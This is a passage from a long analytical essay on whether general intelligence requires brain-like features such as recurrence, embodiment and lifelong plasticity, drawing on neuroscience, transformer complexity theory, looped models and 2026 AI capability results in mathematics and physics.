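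A delay shows only that the brain needs more time, which it might use for something other than feedback. Kar and James DiCarlo later tested feedback more directly. Neuroscience News' *Neural Pathway Crucial to Successful Rapid Object Recognition in Primates* reports that they temporarily switched off part of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that sends signals back towards the visual areas. The monkeys got worse at recognising objects, especially in the images that the IT cortex takes longer to process. This ablation in a living brain is good evidence that monkeys use feedback between distant areas to recognise difficult images.

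Human vision also seems to use recurrence. For *Recurrence is required to capture the representational dynamics* (2019), Kietzmann, Spoerer and colleagues recorded the magnetic fields of 15 people's brains as they looked at 92 images. The distinction between living and non-living things was clearest in the highest visual region about 160 milliseconds after an image appeared, and in an intermediate region about 100 milliseconds later. That order is hard to explain if information only travels from lower to higher regions.

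They also trained artificial networks to reproduce these changes and tested them on new images. The feedforward networks had about as many parameters as the recurrent ones, and their units could build up activity over time. One measure was how the average difference between the brain's responses to different images changed over time. The recurrent networks' predictions correlated with the brain data at 0.95 in the lowest region and 0.97 in the highest, compared with 0.83 and 0.47 for the feedforward networks. The recurrent networks also classified 73.9% of objects correctly, compared with about 64% for the feedforward networks. But Kietzmann and colleagues equalised the parameters by giving the feedforward networks wider filters, not more layers, so the result does not show how a deeper feedforward network would have done.

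Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, tested 15 networks, including deeper feedforward ones, and 218 people on objects that were partly hidden, surrounded by clutter or scrambled, conditions in which people seem to rely on recurrence. Bigger networks did better whether or not they were recurrent. The recurrent networks were no better than the feedforward ones at predicting people's mistakes, and the larger recurrent networks matched the pattern of human confusions less well.

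People can also recognise much of what they see when something interrupts their recurrent processing. A mask, a pattern flashed just after an image, is thought to disrupt feedback while leaving the first forward sweep intact. In *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025) showed a mask either 17 or 600 milliseconds after pictures of everyday objects. The early mask changed how the visual cortex represented the objects from about 100 milliseconds on. In the EEG sessions, people still chose the right answer from two options about 79% of the time with the early mask, compared with 88% with the late one.

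Brains use recurrence to see, particularly when seeing is difficult, and machines can get much of the same benefit from more layers. But vision may not be the best test of whether general intelligence needs recurrence, because recognising an object takes a fraction of a second and therefore few steps, while planning a journey or checking a proof can take thousands.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

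Theorists study a single pass by comparing it to a circuit made of simple gates. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) define the relevant gates as AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half its inputs are 1. A gate can have any number of inputs. The depth of the circuit is the length of the longest chain of gates between an input and the output.

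TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve when their depth stays the same for inputs of any length and their number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A single pass of a transformer can solve only problems in this class, as long as its internal numbers are not too precise. A longer input gives the transformer more tokens to process in parallel, which makes the circuit wider, but the number of layers stays the same.

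TC⁰ circuits can add and multiply long numbers and sort a list, but they apparently can't keep track of something that changes many times. Suppose someone repeatedly shuffles five cups, and each shuffle is one of 60 permitted rearrangements. The obvious way to find the final order is to update the arrangement after every shuffle, but a circuit with a fixed number of layers will run out of layers if there are enough shuffles.

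Writing out intermediate steps, a practice known as chain of thought, removes this limit. After each shuffle, the model writes down the current order of the cups. The next pass reads that order, applies one more shuffle and writes the result. Each pass does only a little work, and the number of passes can grow with the length of the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe each written token as "a kind of recurrent state", and work out how much difference the number of steps makes for an input of length n:

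| Steps written | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Perhaps slightly more, but still not whether a route exists between two places in a network of one-way streets |
| About n | Anything that requires tracking one of a fixed number of states, such as the order of the cups |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n |

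These results describe what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights, which training may not find. The constructions also use a slightly modified transformer. The results rely on conjectures, such as the claim that TC⁰ circuits cannot track the cups, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

Experiments so far agree with the theory. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on the cup problem, stated as multiplication in a group of 60 elements, with sequences of 8 to 128 shuffles. The ones that learned to write the running result solved sequences of every length. When the researchers erased the written steps before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance (1 in 60). Models trained without written steps handled short sequences but failed on longer ones, and those with more layers handled longer sequences before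 failing.

The researchers then repeated the test on ordinary mathematics. They gave two sets of competition problems to openly available reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and erased the models' written steps. Accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning did no harm, but shuffling the individual tokens reduced accuracy as much as erasing everything. This makes sense if the serial work happens during the writing. Once the steps exist, a single pass can find the answer among them in any order, provided each sentence is intact.

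The drop may overstate how much serial work the competition problems need, because a model trained to answer immediately might lose less. Nobody knows how well the best possible single pass would do on them.

### Following fifty pointers

Pointer chasing is the simplest case in which steps seem to depend on one another. For example, 100 numbered boxes each contain the number of another box, and the task is to find which box one reaches after 50 moves from box 1. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) gives the straightforward solution, which is to look in box 1, go to the box it names, look in that one, and so on.

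A language model that writes its steps can do this easily. If box 1 contains 37, it writes 37. On the next pass, attention finds box 37 and copies its contents, say 8, and on the pass after that it finds box 8. Each step takes one lookup, which needs only a few layers, and the model needs to remember only the last number it wrote. After 50 steps, that number is the answer. If the model had to answer without writing steps and could make only one move per layer, it would need at least 50 layers.

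But a transformer can work on all the boxes at once instead of moving one box at a time. In the first round, it replaces the contents of every box with the contents of the box it points to. Box 1 pointed to 37, and box 37 pointed to 8, so box 1 now contains 8, which is two moves away. Repeating this makes each box point four moves ahead after the second round, then eight, sixteen and thirty-two after the next three. Since 50 = 32 + 16 + 2, the model can reach the answer in six rounds by making jumps of two, sixteen and thirty-two as they become available.

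Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, used this trick, called pointer doubling, to build a transformer that follows k pointers in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. That is 7 layers for 50 pointers and 21 for a million. Transformers they trained on the task developed a similar method. Their argument that no transformer of reasonable size can do fundamentally better assumes the "one-versus-two cycle" conjecture, which concerns how many rounds of messages a group of computers needs to tell one large ring of points from two rings half the size. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) adds that a model of a given depth can sometimes follow more pointers than doubling allows if the pointers appear in a helpful order.

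Tracking the cups also has a shortcut. A network can combine the first shuffle with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so 128 shuffles take only seven rounds. Any fixed number of layers will eventually be too few as these problems grow, but a modern transformer with dozens of layers could in principle handle enormous ones in a single pass.

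The limit matters most for problems that have no such shortcut. Simulating an arbitrary computer program is the standard example, because what the program does at step 1,000 can depend on everything it did before, and nobody knows a general way to skip ahead. Complexity theorists believe no general shortcut exists but have not proved it.

Training also does not always find a shortcut that exists. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on invented facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", then had them answer questions such as "Who is the teacher of Jennifer's instructor?" without writing any steps. On the larger of two datasets, with 500 people and 20 kinds of relation, the models needed 20,000 example questions to learn to combine two facts. Three facts took ten times as many examples, and four took a hundred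 times as many. The models looked up the facts one after another in successive layers instead of using the doubling shortcut.

The results probably differ because Sanford's task puts all the pointers in the text, where they can be updated in parallel, while Yao's facts are stored in the weights. Training on easier questions first reduced the amount of data needed but did not stop that amount from growing. A model that can write "Jennifer's instructor is Robert" before continuing needs to know only the separate facts. Writing out the steps therefore reduces the training data needed as well as the number of layers.

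### Are language models already recurrent?

A language model that generates text one token at a time is recurrent if a loop through written output counts, although a single pass through it is not. According to the theory, recurrence lets a system take as many steps in sequence as a problem requires, and written steps allow this up to the length of the context. There is a strong case that general intelligence needs this ability, since a system limited to a fixed number of steps will fail on problems that people solve slowly with pencil and paper. There is no comparable case that the steps must happen in lateral or top-down connections.

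Critics reply that this loop is a poor imitation of the brain's. They call language models stateless because everything a model carries from one step to the next can be recovered from the text. Unlike a person, a model could be switched off halfway through an answer and replaced by a fresh copy on another machine, which would continue the same way from the transcript, apart from any randomness in choosing tokens.

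The model's state is useful for solving problems because later steps can use the results of earlier ones. The state can be written down, but that does not make it useless, just as a computer's memory is still useful even though it can be copied to another machine.

A more precise objection is that transformers lack feedback. In the brain, a result computed in a higher area can change what a lower area does next. In a transformer, upper layers can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but lower layers can use what upper layers computed only through the tokens the model outputs. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits. A detailed intermediate result, such as a partial representation of a geometric figure, therefore has to be written out one token at a time before the lower layers can use it.

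According to integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, a purely feedforward network has no conscious experience, even if it behaves exactly like a recurrent network that is conscious. This doesn't show that intelligence needs recurrence, because under the theory the two networks could do the same things.

### Models that loop internally

In 2025, several groups tested whether richer feedback would help by building transformers that send their internal numbers through the same layers again before producing a token. This is the reverse of the unrolled network described earlier, because one set of layers is reused in place of many.

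In February 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues introduced Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that can repeat a block of four layers as many times as its user wants. When Huginn could also write out its working, it solved almost none of a set of school mathematics problems with one repetition and more than a quarter with 32. Another group later asked it to answer without written steps and found that extra repetitions helped only a little, and that it still scored far lower than when it wrote out its reasoning.

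In October, a team at ByteDance released Ouro, which passes each token through its layers up to four times. Its versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters scored about as well as ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion. Looping made the models better at combining facts but did not let them store more facts per parameter. Four passes through 1.4 billion parameters take about as much arithmetic as one pass through 5.6 billion, so looping saves memory but not computation. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte described the same trade-off for the brain.

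The most brain-inspired design was the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence published in June 2025. It has only 27 million parameters, divided between a fast module for detailed calculation and a slow module for planning. The two modules are modelled on brain areas that work at different speeds. The model repeatedly revises a complete answer instead of writing out steps. In October, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model, which replaces the two modules with a single two-layer network. Both models learned each kind of puzzle from about 1,000 examples, plus altered copies of those examples.

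| Test | Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Tiny Recursive Model |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard Sudoku | 55.0% | 87.4% |
| Finding the shortest path through large mazes | 74.5% | 85.3% |
| ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles | 40.3% | 44.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2, a harder set | 5.0% | 7.8% |

Experiments that changed parts of these models suggest that their scores depended on looping rather than on resemblance to the brain. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, replaced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size and got nearly the same score. Letting the model revise its answer eight times instead of once roughly doubled its score. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that using separate fast and slow networks lowered the Sudoku score from 87.4% to 82.4%. Changing the training method had the largest effect. The score was only 56.5% when the training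 algorithm adjusted the weights using just the last step of each loop, as it had for the earlier model, so much of the gain came from training the network through the whole loop.

These results are striking for such small networks, but they do not show anything like general intelligence, because each network solves only the kind of puzzle it trained on. Sudoku also suits this approach unusually well, because the network can correct a wrong digit anywhere in the grid on the next round, whereas a model that writes its answer from left to right cannot change a digit once it has written it.

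Internal loops do not automatically remove the limit on depth. A proof by He and colleagues shows that running a transformer any fixed number of times is still equivalent to a circuit of fixed depth, which includes models that loop four or sixteen times. To escape the limit, the number of loops has to grow with the size of the problem. A model that reasons by writing text can continue until its context is full, so it can currently carry out longer chains of reasoning than these looped networks can.

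## Could the requirement be the whole package, or being alive?

Each of the five features seems to have a substitute on its own, but brains have all five at once. Some researchers think general intelligence depends on the combination. Others attribute it to a single learning algorithm that the brain's parts carry out, or to being alive.

### Several features at once

Gerald Edelman, who ran the Neurosciences Institute in California, sometimes asked the staff which feature of the brain was most important if they had to pick one. Eugene Izhikevich said the neuron. Jeffrey Krichmar said anatomy, because brains tolerate a wide range of neural activity, but a stroke in one key area can leave a person in a vegetative state.

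Krichmar (2018), in *Neurorobotics*, tells this story and then offers a list instead of a single feature. The first three items come from a 2017 essay by Jeff Hawkins, who founded the brain-research company Numenta:

- Learning by rewiring: brains learn quickly, a little at a time, and throughout life.
- Sparse representations: brains have little energy to spare, so they must represent information efficiently.
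- Embodiment: sensing and moving are combined throughout the system.

Krichmar adds prediction and value systems, which pick out what matters in the surroundings. Krichmar argues that researchers must address all five features together, because biological intelligence, the only working example, has them all, and artificial systems without them work only in narrow domains after long, specialised training.

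The point about narrow domains was fair in 2018, when the best-known systems played Atari games and Go. A single language model can now write software, prove theorems and, to a limited degree, operate a humanoid robot. Such a model predicts, and reward training gives it something like a value system, but it does not rewire itself while in use.

A claim that all five features are necessary is also easier to refute than a claim about one of them, because a generally intelligent system that lacked any one of the five would be a counterexample. A weaker and more plausible claim is that a system can do without any one feature if the others compensate, but not without several. Similarly, a four-engine airliner can keep flying after losing one engine, but not after losing all four. Engineers could not detect this kind of dependence by removing one feature at a time. They would have to test combinations,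 and five features give 32 of them.

Krichmar's robots show this kind of compensation. Darwin X, which had a simulated hippocampus, learned to find a hidden platform in all nine runs, though its wiring differed slightly in each. Sometimes it headed straight for the platform, and sometimes it bounced off the walls to get there. Biologists call it degeneracy when parts with different structures can do the same job. But if a brain's parts can stand in for one another, a nonbiological part might be able to stand in for them too.

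Bakshi also proposes a set of requirements but concedes that the case for some is stronger than for others. Bakshi defends symbol grounding and causal reasoning, which are functions, more firmly than embodiment and social intelligence, which may only be properties of the one general intelligence available for study.

### Byrnes on the cortex

Steven Byrnes thinks the brain's parts matter mainly because of the algorithm they run. Byrnes (2026), in *My AGI safety research*, a review dated December 4, restates a view that he has held since at least 2019. The full argument has four steps:

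1. Human intelligence comes mainly from one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex.
2. That algorithm is different from language models and more powerful.
3. Nobody yet knows how it works.
4. Someone will eventually reverse-engineer it or invent something similar, and AGI will follow.

Some of the best evidence for a uniform algorithm comes from ferrets. In experiments published in 2000, Mriganka Sur's group at MIT rerouted signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That region developed cells tuned to the angle of lines, much as the visual cortex does, and the ferrets responded to the signals as something they saw. This suggests that the same tissue can learn to process sound or sight, depending on its input.

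Byrnes goes further and argues that the cortex learns "from scratch", beginning life without useful knowledge. On this view, the hypothalamus and brainstem direct this learning through evolved drives such as hunger and pain. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes distinguishes this kind of learning from mere plasticity. A video game keeps updating its record of a player's health without learning anything, so lasting change is not enough to explain intelligence.

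Neuroscientists and psychologists disagree about whether the cortex learns from scratch. The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly thinks it does, and Byrnes expects Hawkins would accept most of the theory. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby think evolution built specialised abilities into the mind. Good evidence that the newborn cortex already contains such abilities would count against Byrnes's first step.

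Byrnes's requirement is functional. He doubts that a whole body matters, citing the Irish writer Christopher Nolan (not the film director), who had lifelong quadriplegia. If hormones or a body do turn out to matter, he says, programmers can simulate them. His argument also doesn't show that AGI requires the cortex's algorithm. If that algorithm can do everything people do, copying it would be sufficient for AGI, which Byrnes loosely expects in 5 to 25 years, but other algorithms might work too.

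Byrnes's doubts about language models do lead to specific predictions. One is that they cannot write a business plan, found a company and build it up over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. He compares today's models to people who could do parts of the job but needed angels to keep assigning them tasks. If an AI built like today's models did the whole job without help, that would refute the claim that language models fall far short.

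Failure would be harder to interpret. The test takes years, the best current models have existed for only months, and company law usually requires human directors. A model might also fail because it forgets what it learned last quarter, a problem that better memory might fix without a new learning algorithm. A shorter test, such as running a small shop for several months, would give an earlier answer.

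Byrnes also argues that billions of language models left alone for thousands of years could not invent language unless their training data already contained it. People can do this. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language after schools brought them together around 1980. But a language model without language in its training data is hardly a language model, so the comparison mostly tests imitation as a way of learning. In 2017 Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel used rewards and no human language to train simulated agents, which developed a simple code for directing one another. The code is far from a real language, but it shows that the first step toward one does not require a cortex.

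The premise most open to doubt is that language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitation and cannot work things out beyond what people have already done, but no human had found the operator that settled the invariant subspace problem. Byrnes could reply that mathematics suits machines unusually well because a computer can check each proof, whereas it may take years to learn whether a new business or a new science works. That reply is reasonable, but it narrows the claimed limit from all discovery to discovery without quick feedback.

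### The many uses of an engine block

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue that no program can be generally intelligent, however closely it imitates the brain. They start from affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what surroundings offer a creature. For example, a step offers a way up, and a locked door prevents entry.

Objects offer more than their designers intended. An engine block drives a car, but it can also serve as a tractor's chassis, a paperweight or a wine rack, and someone could crack a coconut on one of its corners. Knowing that it makes a good paperweight does not tell anyone that it can open coconuts. The argument runs as follows:

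1. General intelligence requires improvising, which means finding new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list an object's possible uses in advance or deduce one use from another.
3. A program can work only with the categories and relations it starts with, and with what follows from them.
4. So no program can find a truly new use, and none can be generally intelligent.

They compare a program to a box of Lego bricks. The bricks can be combined in a vast number of ways, but every combination follows their built-in rules. Someone with sticky tape and a knife can ignore those rules.

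The weak point is the inference that a program cannot find the uses because nobody can list them. A program does not need a list of uses to produce a new one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible phrases of 20 tokens. Nobody has listed them, yet they include "crack the coconut on the corner of the engine block" and almost any other short suggestion a person could make. People also describe new ideas by recombining a fixed set of letters. The hard part is picking out the few useful phrases, and we would need experiments to find out whether a machine can learn to do that.

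Roli and colleagues would reply that programs can't select useful ideas. They imagine a robot that must open a coconut using only an engine block. By moving at random, it might learn that the block is hard and sharp and that the block can move to the left, but it would not know which fact matters. If it already had a rule that hard corners break brittle things, they say, it would not be discovering anything new. By that standard, a person who opened the coconut would not be discovering anything either, since most adults already know that rule.

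This standard also makes the claim difficult to test. When a neural network finds an unexpected pattern, Roli and colleagues attribute it to categories implicit in the training. If every success can be explained this way, none can count against their claim. They could fix this by saying beforehand what would count as new. For example, an experimenter could give a robot an object invented last week, which no text describes, and a problem that can be solved only by combining several of the object's unrelated properties. Repeated failure where people succeed would support their view, and reliable success would count against it.

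Quoting the mathematician William Byers, Roli and colleagues hold that creativity in mathematics "does not come out of algorithmic thought". They illustrate this with Andrew Wiles's description of research as stumbling round a dark room until one finds the light switch. Their claim was tested in 2026, when a program proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to 76,000. Cutting 99.6% of a proof without breaking it seems to require telling what is relevant, which Roli and colleagues say a program cannot do. They could reply that people chose the problem, but their claim was about insight as well as goals.

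Two of their concessions weaken the argument's bearing on AGI. They accept that a formal model can always be extended to include a behaviour it missed, although no model will ever capture every behaviour. A machine could do all the work people do without meeting that standard. They also concede that it may be impossible to tell real agency from a sophisticated imitation by observation, in which case their argument may have no practical importance. They reply that their theory explains more about organisms, including how they repair themselves. That is a reason to use it in biology, but forecasting which jobs machines will do requires knowing how the machines will behave.

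### Goals of one's own

Jaeger's *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) puts more weight on self-maintenance. A cell makes the proteins and membranes that keep it working, a property called autopoiesis. Because the cell has to keep itself going, some things are good or bad for it, so even a bacterium swimming towards food has a goal of its own. A program gets its instructions, targets and hardware from outside. Jaeger infers that a program can never set its own goals, and therefore can never be generally intelligent.

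The conclusion depends on counting goal-setting as part of general intelligence, along with common sense and handling ambiguity. Jaeger accepts that programs may outdo people at specific tasks, so much of the argument is about which systems should be called generally intelligent. Goal-setting, like innate drives, matters much less if AGI means the ability to do cognitive work.

Jaeger does predict one specific failure, that a purely formal system can have no double meanings. In 2022 Google's language model PaLM explained a joke that relies on one. In the joke, a whale joins a team working on Google's computer chips and teaches the team to communicate between "pods", which can mean groups of chips or groups of whales.

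The prediction that a language model will never set its own goals is harder to check. Jaeger traces any goal a program pursues back to the people who built or trained it. One could equally trace an animal's hunger back to natural selection. Jaeger would say that the goal is now the animal's own because it helps the animal survive. That is a difference, but nobody has shown that it limits what a system can do. Bacteria have goals in this sense, and most language models can do far more cognitive work than a bacterium.

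Jaeger also predicts that AGI, if anyone creates it, will come from a biological laboratory. AGI running in a data centre would refute this prediction. But his theory does not clearly require biology, since he says that life differs from other matter in its organisation rather than its composition. A machine that built and repaired its own parts would have the required organisation, whatever its materials. So the life view is a claim of functional necessity, though no software running on ordinary chips performs the function it requires, physical self-manufacture.

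Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith similarly argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is impossible because nobody can perfectly model the human brain and nervous system. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they show only that this is impossible in practice with current mathematics, and do not rule out other kinds of theory. AGI may not need a perfect model of a person in any case.

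### Computing that dies with its hardware

A program can move from one computer to another, but a person's knowledge dies with the brain that holds it. In 2022, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton called computing "mortal" if what the system has learned is lost when its hardware dies. *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) argues that intelligence is closely tied to a system's survival in surroundings that could destroy it, and that separating software from hardware wastes energy. It concludes that AGI "may" require mortal computation.

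Most of the concrete support for this cautious conclusion is about energy, which makes it an argument for practical necessity. Ororbia and Friston cite Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = k T ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A 32-bit addition on the 0.1-picojoule estimate used for spiking models takes about a million times the minimum for erasing 32 bits, so chips could improve enormously. But the minimum applies to every machine, including those that run copyable software.

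Their more practical point is that moving data takes far more energy than arithmetic. A chip like NorthPole uses less energy to move data and can still run a program copied from elsewhere.

Copying also saves energy. Ororbia and Friston cite an estimate of 1,287 megawatt-hours for training GPT-3, an early large language model. A 20-watt brain uses about 3.2 megawatt-hours by the age of 18, so the training took about as much energy as 400 brains use by that age. But the model had to be trained only once, however many copies the developer runs. If copyable systems did the full range of cognitive work at an affordable cost, that would count against the claim that AGI needs mortal computation.

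Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, treat life as a source of designs. They define intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means and find it in tissues as well as brains. When researchers grew tadpoles with an eye on the tail, connected to the spinal cord instead of the brain, the tadpoles could still learn from what the eye saw. Flatworms whose heads disintegrated in a barium solution grew new heads that tolerated barium, by changing the activity of only a few genes.

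They draw five design principles from such cases, including building systems from parts that are themselves active problem-solvers and continually rebuilding abilities. The paper discloses that Levin's laboratory receives funding from a company that hopes to develop AI inspired by biology. The principles are suggestions for engineers, and the paper offers no proof that intelligence needs them. The flatworms may count against some narrower claims, because their cells found a new solution to a problem without relying on a working brain.

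Pezzulo and Levin also propose comparing minds by their "cognitive light cone", the size in space and time of the largest goal a system can pursue. A bacterium tracks the sugar around it, while a person can work to stabilise food prices for the next century. This measure could make their approach testable. If agents built without the five principles kept failing at goals that extended beyond a few weeks, while agents built with them succeeded, engineers would have a reason to treat the principles as practically necessary. If agents without the principles went on handling longer and longer goals, that reason would disappear.

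## How far have AI systems got without these features?

Nobody has yet built a system that does the full range of human cognitive work, so no machine is a full counterexample to a necessity claim. But language models run without any of the five biological mechanisms, so any part of general intelligence they have doesn't depend on those mechanisms.

The table describes the strongest models of late 2026. Their developers do not publish complete designs, so the table is based on the assumption that these models resemble openly described transformers. Each row gives the achievement most relevant to its feature, and models managed all of these achievements without any of the five mechanisms.

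| Feature | Biological mechanism | Functional equivalent | What models have done without the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | Absent | Yes: ordinary numbers | Solved 49 of 50 research calculations in theoretical physics |
| Neuromodulation | Absent | Partial: reward training and attention, but no drives | Become expert at programming and mathematics, largely through reward training |
| Continual plasticity | Absent in ordinary use | Partial: context, notes and periodic retraining | Completed about half of the tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person 27 hours |
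| Embodiment | Absent | Partial: running commands on a computer and reading the results, or controlling a robot | Succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at controlling a simulated humanoid |
| Recurrence | Absent within a single pass | Yes: written steps that become input to later passes | Proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with a mathematician |

### Tasks that take people days

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon". As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers estimate how long a human expert takes to do each task, then fit a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

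p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes an expert t hours, and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 27 hours and k is 0.6, the model succeeds on about 80% of tasks that take a person 2.7 hours and about 20% of those that take 270.

The longest AI time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

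The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. METR (2026) notes that its January 2026 task set had only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, so results on long tasks were noisy. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, estimates a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

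Someone who spends 27 hours, more than three working days, on a software project learns a good deal along the way. A model has to do the same with fixed weights, using only its context and its notes. So an AI system can finish a project of a few days without changing its weights, at least in software. The result does not show whether a model could get better at a job over several months.

### Proofs and calculations

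The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the "nontrivial" zeros of a function called the zeta function lie on a single line. These zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis in the summer of 2026, but raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

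On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a full proof, found with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof was written in Lean and that, by the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed every step with several proof-checkers. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge also tried to produce a version people could read, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages.

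Claude helped to solve the problem without spiking neurons or a body. About three months earlier, in August, a sceptic could have cited Claude's failure to solve it as a sign that the problem needed something only brains have.

However, the team that proved the Riemann hypothesis included a human, whose brain has all five features, so work that AI systems do alone is a better test of how far they can get without them. In September 2026, Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that an internal OpenAI model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move. Only one other of the seven Millennium Prize Problems had ever been solved. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) reports that some of the people who prompted AI agents to solve open mathematical problems had no formal training in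 mathematics.

Chandra and colleagues also ran the most careful test of AI systems working alone. They collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics and gave the agents no hints. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and physicists in neighbouring specialties much longer.

To solve one problem about black holes, a physicist would find a paper on a similar problem in five dimensions, adapt its equations to four, and write a program to solve them. One of the original paper's authors took about a day to do this. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer.

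GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 physics problems, for an average of under $3 each. The researchers first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the experts then found errors in their own solutions. It still solved 46 without web access, which suggests it had memorised much of the physics literature.

The problems require known techniques, and Chandra and colleagues did not include any important open questions. The result is still strong evidence that expert calculation in physics does not need any of the five mechanisms, but it is weaker evidence that the rest of a physicist's job can be done without them.

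### Work that nobody can mark

AI models do much worse when there is no quick way to check the answer. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

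AI systems also perform worse inside AI companies than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the measured one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Real requests can be vague or impossible, which shortens the measured horizon regardless of the model's ability, but this probably doesn't explain all of such a large gap.

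A good researcher who finds a problem too hard will switch to a simpler one that is still interesting. Chandra and colleagues, who are physicists, report that AI agents are not good at this. When asked to suggest new problems, agents dwell on details that a person would find dull. The physicists base this on experience and conversations and have not measured it.

Training methods offer a simpler explanation for these failures than a missing biological feature, such as the drives that make some questions feel worth pursuing. Developers can train a model by reinforcement only when something can score its answers, and scoring is quick for a program or a proof but slow for a research direction. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all of them concentrated in programming and mathematics. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier Claude model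 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

The two explanations predict different patterns of failure. Models complete about half of the checkable tasks that take a person 27 hours, but they do worse than people at scoring a philosophical argument, which usually takes much less time. If they were struggling because their connections cannot change, they should do worst on the longest tasks, whether or not the answers can be checked. There is also no obvious reason why a lack of spikes or recurrence would stop a model from designing a good test but not from proving a theorem.

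The explanation that models lack a drive-like signal is harder to separate from the simpler one, that they lack a score to learn from. People also learn from work that nobody marks, perhaps because they have an internal sense of whether things are going well. If so, the two explanations could describe the same gap. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, and developers have not needed to add artificial emotions to achieve this.

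*PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, has 63 problems that ask models to derive published results and 43 that change the theory's conditions. It reports a related weakness, in that the remaining failures involve theoretical structure and missing arguments as well as algebra. One would expect this from training that rewards the right final answer, since a model can reach that answer with a gap in its argument.

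### Learning on the job and using a body

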